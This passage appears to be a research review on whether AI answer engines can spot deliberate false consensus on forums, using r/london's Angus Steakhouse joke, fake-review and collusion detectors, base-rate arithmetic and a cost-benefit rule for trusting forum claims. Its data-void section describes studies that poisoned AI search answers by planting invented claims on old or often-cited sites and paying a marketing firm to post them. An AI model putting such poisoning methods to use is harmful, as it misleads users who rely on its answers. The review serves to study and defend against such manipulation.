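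That result is less encouraging than it looks. The genuine reviews came from Tripadvisor's users and the fakes from paid workers on another site, so the software may partly have learned to tell two groups of writers apart. *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection* (Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson, 2022) gives this as one possible reason why studies of fake reviews get such different results. Another is that genuine reviewers usually own the product, unlike fake ones. Neither difference would help much on r/london, where the same people write both sincere and insincere posts, and many of them have probably eaten at an Angus Steakhouse.

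General-purpose language models do worse than the old classifier on the same kind of data. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (Qu, Guo and Wang, 2025) tested four models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 1,600 Chicago hotel reviews without giving them examples. The models were right 55 to 67 per cent of the time. Like the students, they classed too many fakes as genuine, catching 19 to 48 per cent of them. Accuracy rose to 60 to 70 per cent when the prompt described patterns behind the telltale words, such as fake reviews dwelling on luxury or repeating a hotel's full name. The patterns also carried over to hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles better than the words themselves did, as one would expect, since someone faking a review of a Houston hotel has little reason to mention Chicago.

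Fluent AI text has made the task harder. For *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), Meng, Harvey and colleagues took 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had OpenAI's o1 model write 25 more, varying their length and including occasional typing errors as instructed. The 288 British adults who read all 50 were right 50.8 per cent of the time. Seven leading models of early 2025 scored between 36 and 50 per cent, and Grok-3, one of the seven, classified every review as real. Most specialised detectors also struggled when *TSM-Bench* (2026) tested them on realistic uses of AI in Wikipedia editing.

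Newer models may well beat those scores, but Meng and colleagues tested whether a machine had written a review, and spotting decoys requires knowing whether the review is honest. A perfect detector of AI text would flag an honest diner who used a chatbot to tidy up a review and pass a Londoner who lied about a sandwich without any help. Similarly, the fluency filter in the Cornell Tech study tended to keep smooth advertisements and remove real people's slang.

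The broadest evidence comes from *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026), which pooled results for 3,653 models on 97 datasets. On datasets that were half truthful and half deceptive, the average accuracy was 74.4 per cent. Trained people who score statements by hand, using checklists of details and inconsistencies, reach about 70 per cent. Large language models, which researchers mostly used without further training, did slightly worse than simple statistical methods. Models of any kind lost about five points when tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on.

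Loconte and colleagues searched for studies in March 2025, so their average of 75 per cent leaves out the much stronger models that have appeared since and shouldn't be treated as a permanent limit. But they also found that only 12.5 per cent of the reports used statements whose truth could be fully verified, and that a quarter reused Ott's hotel reviews or a later extension of them. Data like that would make it hard to recognise a better model.

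### Accounts that act together

A paid campaign can word its reviews however it likes, but it has to post a lot of them. *Spotting Fake Reviewer Groups in Consumer Reviews* (Mukherjee, Liu and Glance, 2012) describes three Amazon accounts that had each reviewed the same three software products and nothing else. All nine reviews gave five stars and appeared within four days. None looked suspicious on its own, and customers had unanimously voted five of them helpful.

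To find such groups, the team's software searched about 110,000 Amazon reviews for sets of two or more people who had all reviewed the same three or more products. It found 7,052. Many were innocent, because people with similar tastes buy similar things, so the software scored each group on eight signs of collusion. One was how close together the reviews appeared. If the first and last reviews of a product are t days apart, the score is

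1 − t / 87

and it is zero after 87 days, a limit that the team estimated from labelled examples. Reviews within four days score 0.95. Another sign was how far the group's average rating differed from everybody else's, divided by four, the largest possible gap on a five-star scale. The software then let suspicion spread: a group became more suspicious if its members belonged to other suspicious groups or reviewed products that such groups had targeted.

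Eight employees of online shopping companies labelled 2,431 of the groups. Their close agreement surprised the team, because people agree poorly about single reviews. Given one group the judges considered fake and one they considered honest, the software ranked the fake one as more suspicious 93 to 95 per cent of the time. The best method that used only the reviews' wording did so 72 to 74 per cent of the time. Behaviour was clearly a better guide than wording, although the comparison somewhat favours the software because the team had given the judges a list of warning signs that included reviews posted close together.

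Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, looked for larger campaigns. Their method draws a link between each account and each product it reviews, or each person it follows, then searches for a block with unusually many links inside it. In its simplest form, the score of a block is

links inside the block / (accounts + products in the block)

The software starts with all the accounts and products and removes one at a time, always the one whose removal leaves the highest score. It reports the highest-scoring block it found along the way, and the team proved that this block scores at least half as high as the best possible one. The full version also gives less weight to links with popular products, which many people review honestly.

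Fake accounts often review a few honest products to look normal, but those reviews fall outside the block and don't change its score. In a record of 1.47 billion Twitter follows from 2009, the method found about 4,000 accounts following about 4,300 others, with 68 per cent of all possible links present. When the team checked a sample by hand, 57 per cent of the followers looked fraudulent or had lost their accounts, compared with 25 per cent of other users with similar numbers of followers. Christos Faloutsos, who advised the team, said in WESA's *CMU Developed Algorithm Detects Fake Twitter Accounts, Yelp Reviews*, "It's near impossible to have 1,000 people follow exactly the same hundred targets."

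The software scores a group by dividing the number of links between accounts and restaurants by the total number of accounts and restaurants. If a firm uses 50 accounts to praise the same ten restaurants, the group has 500 links and 60 accounts and restaurants, so it scores 8.3. The members of r/london had only one target. If 5,000 of them praise Angus Steakhouse, the score is 5,000/5,001, and it stays below 1 however many people join in. Ten food lovers who have honestly reviewed the same ten restaurants score 5, so the software would give them a higher suspicion score than the people making the joke.

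Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own method: a group that works together only once is hard to detect by its behaviour. They thought this mattered little because a paid reviewer can't earn enough from a single review, but a forum's regulars don't need to earn anything. Regulars also appear in the same threads for years because they like the forum, so a search for people who keep appearing together would mostly return its most loyal members. Even professionals can exploit the limit by spreading their work across many accounts. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) cites a campaign on the Chinese network Weibo that used three million fake accounts to follow just 20 customers. The share of possible links it used was close to that of legitimate accounts.

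### Jokes and satire

A joke should be easier to catch than a careful lie, because the people telling it usually want somebody to notice. Reviews claiming that Angus Steakhouse restaurants have their own abattoirs could be recognized as jokes without analyzing the accounts that posted them. But an in-joke may contain nothing odd. "The steak sandwich at Angus Steakhouse is superb" is funny only to readers who know what Londoners think of the chain.

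According to *The Register Gap* (2026), a switch from Standard English into Pidgin in Nigerian public debate can itself mark a remark as sarcastic, and tests built from English alone miss this. On r/london, the restaurant's name can mark sarcasm in the same way. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a research survey, concludes that making models larger does not guarantee that they understand sarcasm, especially when it depends on culture or context. Studies of Reddit have repeatedly found that the surrounding conversation and the writer's history matter for recognizing it.

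Recent satire-detection scores are modest. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026) tested models on sentences that mix languages. Google's Gemma 4 31B was right 62 per cent of the time when simply asked and 64 per cent when it reasoned step by step. Training on examples raised its accuracy to 74 per cent. GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model from OpenAI, scored 54 per cent when simply asked. These are not the strongest models of 2026, which may do much better, and mixed-language sentences are an unusually hard case.

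*Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (2026) includes a newer model family, GPT-5.6, but it sets a different task, which is to explain what articles from The Onion and The Betoota Advocate are making fun of. Both sites publish satire all year round, so anyone who knows their names knows there is a joke to explain, whereas an engine reading a forum first has to notice the joke.

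Retrieval may help detect a deceptive consensus. *The Register Gap* describes earlier work in which giving a model relevant retrieved context improved sarcasm detection by up to about 10 per cent. Before repeating the praise of Angus Steakhouse, an engine could search for what Londoners had written about the chain in earlier years, and it would find decades of contempt. It could do the same for any forum with a long public archive, but it would have nothing to look up if the joke were about a new café.

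An answer engine may miss an author's admission that a story is false. The BBC's *'Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news'* (2025) describes how Ben Black, who runs the community news site Cwmbran Life, announced on 1 April 2020 that Guinness World Records had recognised the Welsh town of Cwmbran for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. Black made up the figure and a quote from a resident, then marked the story as a prank the same afternoon. The next day a national news site copied it without permission, and Black could not get the copy removed. Five years later, Google's AI produced the claim that Cwmbran reportedly had the world's highest concentration of roundabouts, and the claim also appeared on a website for learner drivers.

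The clues that the Cwmbran story was false were its date and Black's own correction. An engine could check for both, but only if it traced the claim back to the page where it began. A test of tone would not have caught the story, because Cwmbran is a new town that really does have a lot of roundabouts, and the claim was plausible enough to fool a newsroom.

### Signs that suit real insiders

A community's regulars have real accounts, write in their own words and may act together only once. To catch them misleading outsiders, a detector would have to compare what they say on one occasion with what they say and do the rest of the time, and several such comparisons seem promising.

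The best-tested sign of a deceptive consensus is a sudden burst of praise. Closeness in time was one of the eight signs that Mukherjee and colleagues used, but they tested it on Amazon reviewers who had promoted several products. On a forum, an honest craze like the one for the Black Pig looks much the same, so a burst there is hardly more than a reason to look further.

The remaining signs are better described as proposals, because they are supported by examples such as r/london rather than by measured error rates.

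An engine could search the rest of the forum for a plan to mislead outsiders, which r/london's members discussed openly. Such a plan is probably the strongest evidence a forum can provide, because it shows both a motive and an intention to act on it. But members can easily hide it by planning in a private chat. The search would also produce some false alarms, because people who sincerely love a restaurant often write things like "please don't tell anyone about this place", and a model would have to distinguish those comments from an actual plan.

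Advice to newcomers might also differ from talk among regulars. Suppose that 30 of 100 replies to visitors recommend a certain restaurant, but only one of 100 replies does when a regular asks where to take a friend. That gap could mean that members recommend different places to outsiders than to each other. It could also arise because visitors want somewhere central that takes walk-ins, while residents want somewhere cheap near home, just as very few Londoners recommend river cruises to each other. The engine would have to compare restaurants that are similar in price and location, which leaves fewer replies to count. This test would also fail in the steakhouse case, because members publicly praised the chain to one another with apparent sincerity.

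An answer engine can check a community's consensus against other sources. If a forum of food critics, a forum for London's chefs and ten years of newspaper reviews all ignore a restaurant that r/london suddenly adores, the praise is suspect. But outsiders may know nothing about a secret cove, and the neighbouring village's forum may have the same reason to keep quiet about it. The joke can also spread to other sites, as it did when members posted their praise of Angus Steakhouse on Google and Tripadvisor, so an engine would do better to use opinions from before the burst of praise. It would still misjudge communities that honestly hold unusual views, which are often the ones worth reading.

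Conduct is harder to fake than praise, because a member who actually eats at Angus Steakhouse has to pay for the meal. London Centric's reporter made a small check of conduct by noticing what diners at the Oxford Circus branch had ordered. An engine could look for passing remarks, such as when a regular asks about a late train home and mentions where they had dinner. These are more believable than recommendations because the writer isn't trying to influence where anyone eats. They are also rare, so an engine would have to read many posts to collect enough.

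Bookings or location data would be more complete, but a total count of visits would not be enough, because tourists fill the steakhouse whether or not Londoners like it. The company would need to know where the forum's own members go, and tracking them to detect a joke about a sandwich would be a grossly disproportionate invasion of privacy. The method could also expose what a community is trying to protect. If the data showed that the villagers who praise the dull beach all swim at the cove, the engine would have detected the decoy by uncovering the secret it was meant to hide.

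### When most threads are honest

Even a detector with an excellent score in the laboratory could be wrong most of the time in use. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 forum threads are deceptive. A detector catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones:

- deceptive threads flagged: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- honest threads flagged: 0.05 × 9,900 = 495

The detector flags 585 threads, and only 15 per cent of them are deceptive. It classifies nearly 95 per cent of all the threads correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99 per cent correctly.

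The result depends heavily on how common deception is:

| Deceptive threads | Threads flagged out of 10,000 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 509 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 585 | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 1,350 | 67% |
| 1 in 2 | 4,750 | 95% |

Ott and colleagues made half of their reviews fake, which corresponds to the last row. Real forums are surely much closer to the first two, though nobody can say exactly where. *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities* (2012) explains that few studies have measured how common deception is, even in hotel reviews, partly because reliable labels are so hard to get. Class imbalance is also a problem in practice. Loconte and colleagues estimated that when nine statements in ten belong to one class, the average model is right 83.6 per cent of the time, whereas always guessing the common class would be right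 90 per cent of the time.

A detector as accurate as their overall average would be far too inaccurate to use here. If 100 of 10,000 threads were deceptive, and it caught 74 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 26 per cent of the honest ones, it would flag 2,648 threads, fewer than 3 per cent of them deceptive. For at least half its flags to be right, a detector that catches 90 per cent of deceptive threads must wrongly flag no more than about 0.9 per cent of honest ones.

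Combining several signs of deception can help a great deal. If the 585 flagged threads go through a second check that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently, 81 deceptive threads and about 25 honest ones remain, so roughly three-quarters of the remaining flags are right. But different signs tend to give false alarms on the same threads. A restaurant that honestly becomes fashionable, for example, will produce both a burst of praise and a break with earlier opinion on the forum. If the second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 248 honest threads remain, and only a quarter of the flags are right.

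A more promising step is to look only where members have something to gain from deception. An engine could skip threads about boilers and bus routes and check only those about scarce places that outsiders might crowd. If one in ten of those threads were deceptive, which is a guess, two-thirds of the same detector's flags would be correct. The engine would still miss any deception on other subjects.

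If the engine discards every flagged thread, it loses more than five honest threads for each deceptive one. It can instead keep the flagged threads and look for someone outside the forum who agrees with them, which takes only the time for 585 extra searches. The detector in the example is far too weak to justify accusing a community or removing its posts, but it would be good enough for choosing which threads to check further.

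### A test that would settle it

All of this evidence comes from related problems, and none of it shows a forum's regulars misleading outsiders together. Ott's fakes came from paid strangers, Mukherjee's groups promoted several products, and the satire tests used sentences and articles collected for their humour. A direct test would need a labelled set of known community deceptions, each matched with sincere threads on a similar subject from the same forum. Loconte and colleagues have called for a large multilingual collection of deceptive statements that many teams could share, and these threads would fit well in it.

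The collection would be difficult to build. The easiest cases to find are those that members confessed to or journalists exposed, such as Glorbo and the steakhouse. Successful decoys rarely become known, so a detector that did well on the exposed cases might still miss every dull, plausible one. The steakhouse joke may also be in current models' training data, in which case the test would measure memory.

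Researchers could instead ask willing communities to write new decoys. Members would tell the researchers in private which places they really like, then write some threads to help outsiders and others to mislead them. The threads should stay on a closed copy of the forum, so that no search engine finds them and nobody acts on the false ones. Consent matters, given the anger over the University of Zurich's secret experiment on Reddit. People writing decoys for a study have less at stake than villagers defending a cove, so researchers would still need the real cases as a check.

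The sincere threads in the test should be chosen as carefully as the deceptive ones. They should include honest crazes, fans begging each other to keep a secret, and communities with odd but genuine tastes, because a detector is most likely to flag these by mistake. About 100 deceptive threads would be enough to measure a catch rate of around 90 per cent to within six percentage points. Showing that false alarms are rare takes more threads. A detector would have to process about 330 sincere threads without a false alarm before anyone could be 95 per cent confident that it flags fewer than 0.9 per cent of sincere threads. The test should also include whole communities that the detector has never seen, because a model could otherwise learn one forum's sense of humour and fail on the next.

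Two groups of human readers should also take the test: outsiders, and regulars of the same forum who had no part in writing the threads. If the regulars can pick out the decoys and the models can't, the clues are in the text and a better model might learn to use them. If the regulars can't either, reading the thread more closely is unlikely to help, and an engine will have to look for evidence outside the forum.

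## Which questions need a forum's answer?

An answer engine that can't recognise a decoy can avoid repeating it by ignoring forums, and for many questions its answers would be just as good. A museum's opening hours, for example, are on the museum's website. But no official page explains which end of a lake is good for fishing in a west wind, or whether a cheap tent lasts a second winter. Ignoring forums would make answers to questions like these much worse, so the small average loss that Zhang and colleagues measured when they blocked eight platforms can be misleading.

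### Data voids

The term "data void" comes from *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018). The paper's example of a harmless one is Harrold-Oklaunion, a place in Texas with roughly 500 people. Google and Bing reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page was mostly entries that weather sites and directories generate for every town in the country. Anyone who wrote about the town and did a little search optimisation could have reached the first page fairly easily.

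Local and hobby questions often go unanswered outside forums. Few people ask them, so publishers earn little by answering, and the knowledge comes from visiting a place repeatedly. The regulars may therefore be the only witnesses, and they lose out if outsiders learn the truth. A tourist who distrusts r/london can read a restaurant critic instead, but someone asking about a river pool has no reviews to consult.

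Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested five known ways of exploiting data voids: breaking news, newly coined terms, outdated terms, unfamiliar names for familiar ideas, and questions that presuppose a conspiracy. A secret cove doesn't fit any of these well. Locals don't have to create a void around it, because their silence keeps one open.

The team invented 56 harmless claims, such as that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red, and published one web page about each. After 25 days they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. Of the 504 answers, 31 per cent cited, used or listed the planted page. The site that hosted the page made the biggest difference. Pages got into 56 per cent of answers if they were on a website more than six years old, 29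 per cent if they were on new sites that the team had submitted to Google by hand, and none if they were on new sites left for search engines to discover. A new post on an old forum also benefits from the site's age.

Only 27 per cent of the answers that cited or used a planted page expressed any doubt about it. Sceptical questions led to more warnings but did not reliably keep the page out of the answer. But every question contained the planted idea, so the study shows what happens when someone asks about a supplement by name. It did not test whether an engine would suggest that supplement to someone who asked what to take, which is closer to what a decoy has to achieve.

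An earlier audit of false political claims also found that obscure questions were the risky ones. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots 13 questions based on Russian disinformation. Of the 416 answers, 34 referred to a network of Kremlin-linked websites, and nearly all of those 34 were responses to narrow questions about details that mainstream news had not covered.

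### The Cactus Gravity Protocol

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of how new posts reach answers, in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. In March 2026 they asked ten AI search platforms 120 questions about products, technical documentation, news, and experience or opinion. The platforms included ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Perplexity and Chinese services such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

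The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 sites, but a few sites received a large share. The 20 most-cited sites received 20.5 per cent of DeepSeek's citations and 70.8 per cent of those from Wenxin, a Chinese service. Citations were less concentrated for news than for products or opinions. Reddit was the most-cited site on both Google's AI search and Grok. On average, eight of a platform's ten most-cited sites accepted posts from ordinary users, though not every page cited from those sites was a user's post.

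The team then tried to join 22 such sites as newcomers, with up to three accounts per site and up to 20 posts per account. Fifteen sites had low or medium barriers to both joining and posting, and 18 reviewed posts within minutes or with no visible delay. Reddit was one of the harder sites, because many of its forums require points from earlier contributions and are strict about deleting posts. Those rules don't stop regulars, who already have the points.

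In April, Liu and colleagues published 27 articles on nine sites that the platforms often cited. The articles covered an invented keyboard, an invented method for handling fuel in microgravity called the Cactus Gravity Protocol, and the real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Each article included made-up names and figures that the team could look for in answers. Within seven days, eight of the ten platforms had cited an article about the protocol.

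| Subject | Platforms that cited an article | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Debate about programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages cover only answers from the day a platform first cited an article on that subject. Over the whole week and all three subjects, 17.5 per cent of answers cited an article and 7.5 per cent repeated an invented detail.

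Much had already been written in the debate about programmers, which probably explains why the new articles had so little effect. The keyboard was also fictional, but the questions about it concerned choosing and buying a keyboard, and plenty of pages cover real ones. Liu and colleagues warn that the subjects differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of competition. Still, the pattern fits the case of r/london's steakhouse joke, which, as far as anyone could tell, failed to take over AI recommendations.

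The team repeated the test with ten more inventions and three posts about each. Nine appeared in at least one answer. The exception was an aroma storage box, apparently because the platforms misread its name and looked for something else, not because of competition. In contrast, 51 per cent of answers cited a post about an invented snack shop. But the questions seem to have named the inventions, and getting the shop cited that way is easier than getting it recommended to somebody who only asks where to eat. Liu and colleagues do not claim they could reliably change recommendations.

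Their test of five real but little-visited travel destinations comes closest to the case of a local secret. For each place, they wrote two matching articles with conflicting claims, one for a site that AI platforms often cited and one for a site they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site appeared in answers first every time. One rarely cited site needed 20 articles before any platform picked one up, and 40 articles on a self-hosted blog got no citations in a week. Somebody who wants to mislead visitors about a quiet place would therefore do better with one post on an often-cited site than with many on their own blog.

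Paying someone else to do this can also be cheap. Liu and colleagues paid a marketing firm $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. Within 28 minutes of payment, the firm had published 13 posts on five sites. Within another hour, Doubao had cited one of them and repeated its invented details. This was a single purchase on a subject with no competition, so it doesn't show how often such purchases succeed.

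Deleting false posts helps only partly. When the team removed its 27 articles after 11 days, Doubao kept citing the ones about the protocol until the test ended on day 15. Golebiewski and boyd point out that removal also leaves the void open for the next person, so somebody has to publish something good to fill it. A council could do this for swimming by listing its safe beaches, but it could not do it for a secret cove without revealing where it is.

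### What people want from forums

People often ask answer engines for more than facts. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 24,000 conversations in which users were shown two anonymous AI answers to compare. Only 19.3 per cent of the prompts asked for a simple fact. The rest asked for things like recommendations, explanations and guidance, where other people's experience is more likely to help.

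From about 12,000 votes, the team estimated how strongly each feature of an answer went with winning. If two answers are otherwise equal and one leads by one unit on a feature's normalised scale, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−β))

where β is the feature's coefficient. For the number of citations β was 0.209, which gives a 55 per cent chance. Citing community platforms had a coefficient of 0.061, or 51.5 per cent, and technical sites such as Stack Overflow did about as well. Wikipedia's coefficient was −0.071, or 48 per cent. Users therefore leaned towards community sources, but only slightly, and the community category included newsletters on Substack as well as discussion sites. The results are also only correlations.

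These votes are poor evidence that community sources are more accurate. In a smaller sample, users rewarded irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) almost as much as citations that supported the answer (0.29). An engine that learned from such votes might therefore cite more forums without becoming more reliable.

An engine can also use a forum and lose what made the forum valuable. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) put 10,000 questions to Reddit Answers, Reddit's own AI search, three times each in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*. It favoured comments that were already prominent, and formal instructions over personal experience. Its rewrites of the comments it chose used "I" and "my" sharply less often. "I camped in it last January and the seams leaked" may turn into general advice about tents. The reader then can't tell that the advice came from somebody's experience with the tent, which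 no official source could have reported.

### How accurate forum answers are

Researchers have mostly checked forum answers about health, which they can compare with medical reference works. Farrell (2018) did this for two parenting forums in *Accuracy of online discussion forums on common childhood ailments*. The references at least partly supported 54 per cent of the advice on one forum and 47 per cent on the other, and at least partly refuted 16 and 6 per cent respectively. They contained no evidence either way on roughly a quarter of the advice, much of it about natural remedies. Advice on colds agreed with the references 90 per cent of the time, but advice on rashes only 55 per cent. One librarian made all these judgements, so the exact figures are uncertain.

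Farrell concluded that the forums were not a major source of misinformation, and cited a 2016 paper by Cole, Watkins and Kleine in support. *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums* examined 25 threads on Reddit, Mumsnet and Patient and reached a similar conclusion. That conclusion seems fair for advice about colds. It is less reassuring for the advice that nobody could check, because readers have no other source to correct it.

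A forum can be fairly accurate without being the best source available. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* compared answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Reddit replies from accounts tagged as physicians. Assessors rated the Reddit replies worse in every category except references. The categories included empathy, so the comparison didn't test accuracy alone, but it suggests that an engine gains little by consulting a forum on an ordinary medical question.

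Parents on these forums have no obvious reason to mislead one another about croup, so the studies measure honest mistakes, not deception.

### Three tests

An engine could decide how to treat a forum by asking how much harm a false answer would do, whether it can check the claim elsewhere, and whether insiders gain from misleading people. This is a synthesis of the evidence, and no study has tested it as a whole. The earlier rule for excluding forums weighed the chance that a claim is false (p) and the harm it then does (H) against the benefit of a true one (B). Adding c, the share of false claims that a check would catch, brings in all three tests. If B counts only benefits that other sources don't provide, using the forum is worthwhile when

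(1 − p) × B > p × (1 − c) × H

The harm test determines H, the checking test determines c, and the insiders' motive to mislead raises p. In a data void, nobody else has the answer, so B is high and c is close to zero. The questions that most need a forum's answer are therefore often those where its lies are hardest to catch.

| Question | Harm if false | Check elsewhere | Do insiders gain? | Treatment of the forum |
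|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this restaurant good? | Low | Critics, menus | Sometimes | Check, then attribute |
| Is this mushroom edible? | Possibly fatal | An expert with the mushroom | Rarely | Omit, except for warnings |
| Where can I fish? | Usually low | Seldom | Often | Attribute, or omit a guarded spot |
| How do I fix this software error? | Usually low | Documentation, or trying it | Rarely | Use |
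| Is this supplement safe? | High | Only if it is well studied | Sellers do | Omit, except for warnings |

London has plenty of restaurant critics, so an engine can look for one who agrees with a forum's recommendation and was already writing before any sudden burst of praise. In a village with no critics, the engine can pass on the recommendation as one forum's opinion, since the worst likely result is a bad meal.

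Foragers have good reason to lie about where they pick mushrooms, but little reason to lie about which are poisonous. The danger is honest error, which the person asking probably won't notice. In *Low fungal knowledge and limited identification skills*, laypeople in Germany correctly identified an average of two out of 12 local species and judged edibility correctly for 36 per cent. Photographs are a weak basis for identification, even for experts. *Species identification by conservation practitioners using online images* (Austen, Bindemann and colleagues, 2018) found low agreement among people licensed to survey newts, and fungi may be no easier.

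Mushroom experts offer a better check. According to *Epidemiology and clinical aspect of mushroom poisonings in South Sardinia*, a readily available service of such experts helped to identify the species or family in nearly 99 per cent of poisoning cases. Sixty of those cases involved edible species. Earlier studies attribute such poisonings to bad storage, transport or cooking, so even a correct name doesn't guarantee a safe meal. An engine should never call a mushroom safe on a forum's word. It can pass on a forum's warning, because someone who heeds a false alarm only misses a meal.

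**A fishing spot** is the hardest of the five, because the forum may be the only source and its members may want the spot to themselves. Suppose half of its public tips are decoys and no check is possible. If a wasted morning is half as bad as a good morning is good, the formula gives 0.5 against 0.25, so the tip is still worth passing on. The engine should name the forum and mention that nobody else confirms the tip. It should leave out a little-known spot that more visitors would damage. It should get information on licences, tides and access rights from the authorities.

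Forum members gain nothing by hiding the fix for a software error, and the user finds out within minutes whether it works. Suppose 30 per cent of old fixes fail, trying them safely exposes nine failures in ten, and an undetected failure does twice as much harm as a working fix does good. The formula then gives an expected benefit of 0.7 and an expected harm of 0.06, so the engine should use the forum freely. Before recommending a command that deletes files or turns off security, it should check the command against the documentation.

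On a supplement forum, ordinary members may be sincere, but sellers post among them, and the substance may be too obscure for any medical reference to cover. If one claim in ten is false, no check is possible, and the harm from a false claim is 100 times the benefit of a true one, the formula gives an expected benefit of 0.9 against an expected harm of 10. Little direct evidence exists on how good such advice is. In *The quality and scope of health information on online drug platforms*, four psychiatrists gave 25 posts from a Polish drug forum an average score of 35.7 on a scale from 13 to 65, slightly below the midpoint. An engine should not take a dose or a claim of safety from a forum. It can report that members describe a bad reaction, with a note that nobody has confirmed it.

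The engine has to apply the tests to each claim, not to each forum or subject. Relying on a regular's opinion of a restaurant's curry carries little risk, but if the same regular wrongly says the curry contains no nuts, someone with an allergy could die.

### Measuring what forums add

Researchers could test this sorting by running the same engine with and without forum passages and checking whether its answers are correct. People would eat at the recommended restaurants, engineers would run the software fixes, and anglers would fish the suggested spots. Toxicologists and mushroom experts would judge the dangerous answers so that nobody had to act on them.

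If forums raised the share of good answers from 70 to 80 per cent, researchers would need about 290 questions of each kind for each version of the engine to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Giving both versions the same questions would usually reduce that number. Researchers would also have to record how many forum claims were false, how many of those a check caught, and how much harm the rest would have done, because one fatal answer among hundreds of good ones would barely change an average score.

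The results could prove the sorting wrong. The sorting predicts that forums add a lot to answers about software and little to answers about mushrooms, and that false tips are more common where insiders gain from them. If anglers are as honest about fishing spots as programmers are about error messages, the test of motive is useless, and engines that apply it will discard good advice.
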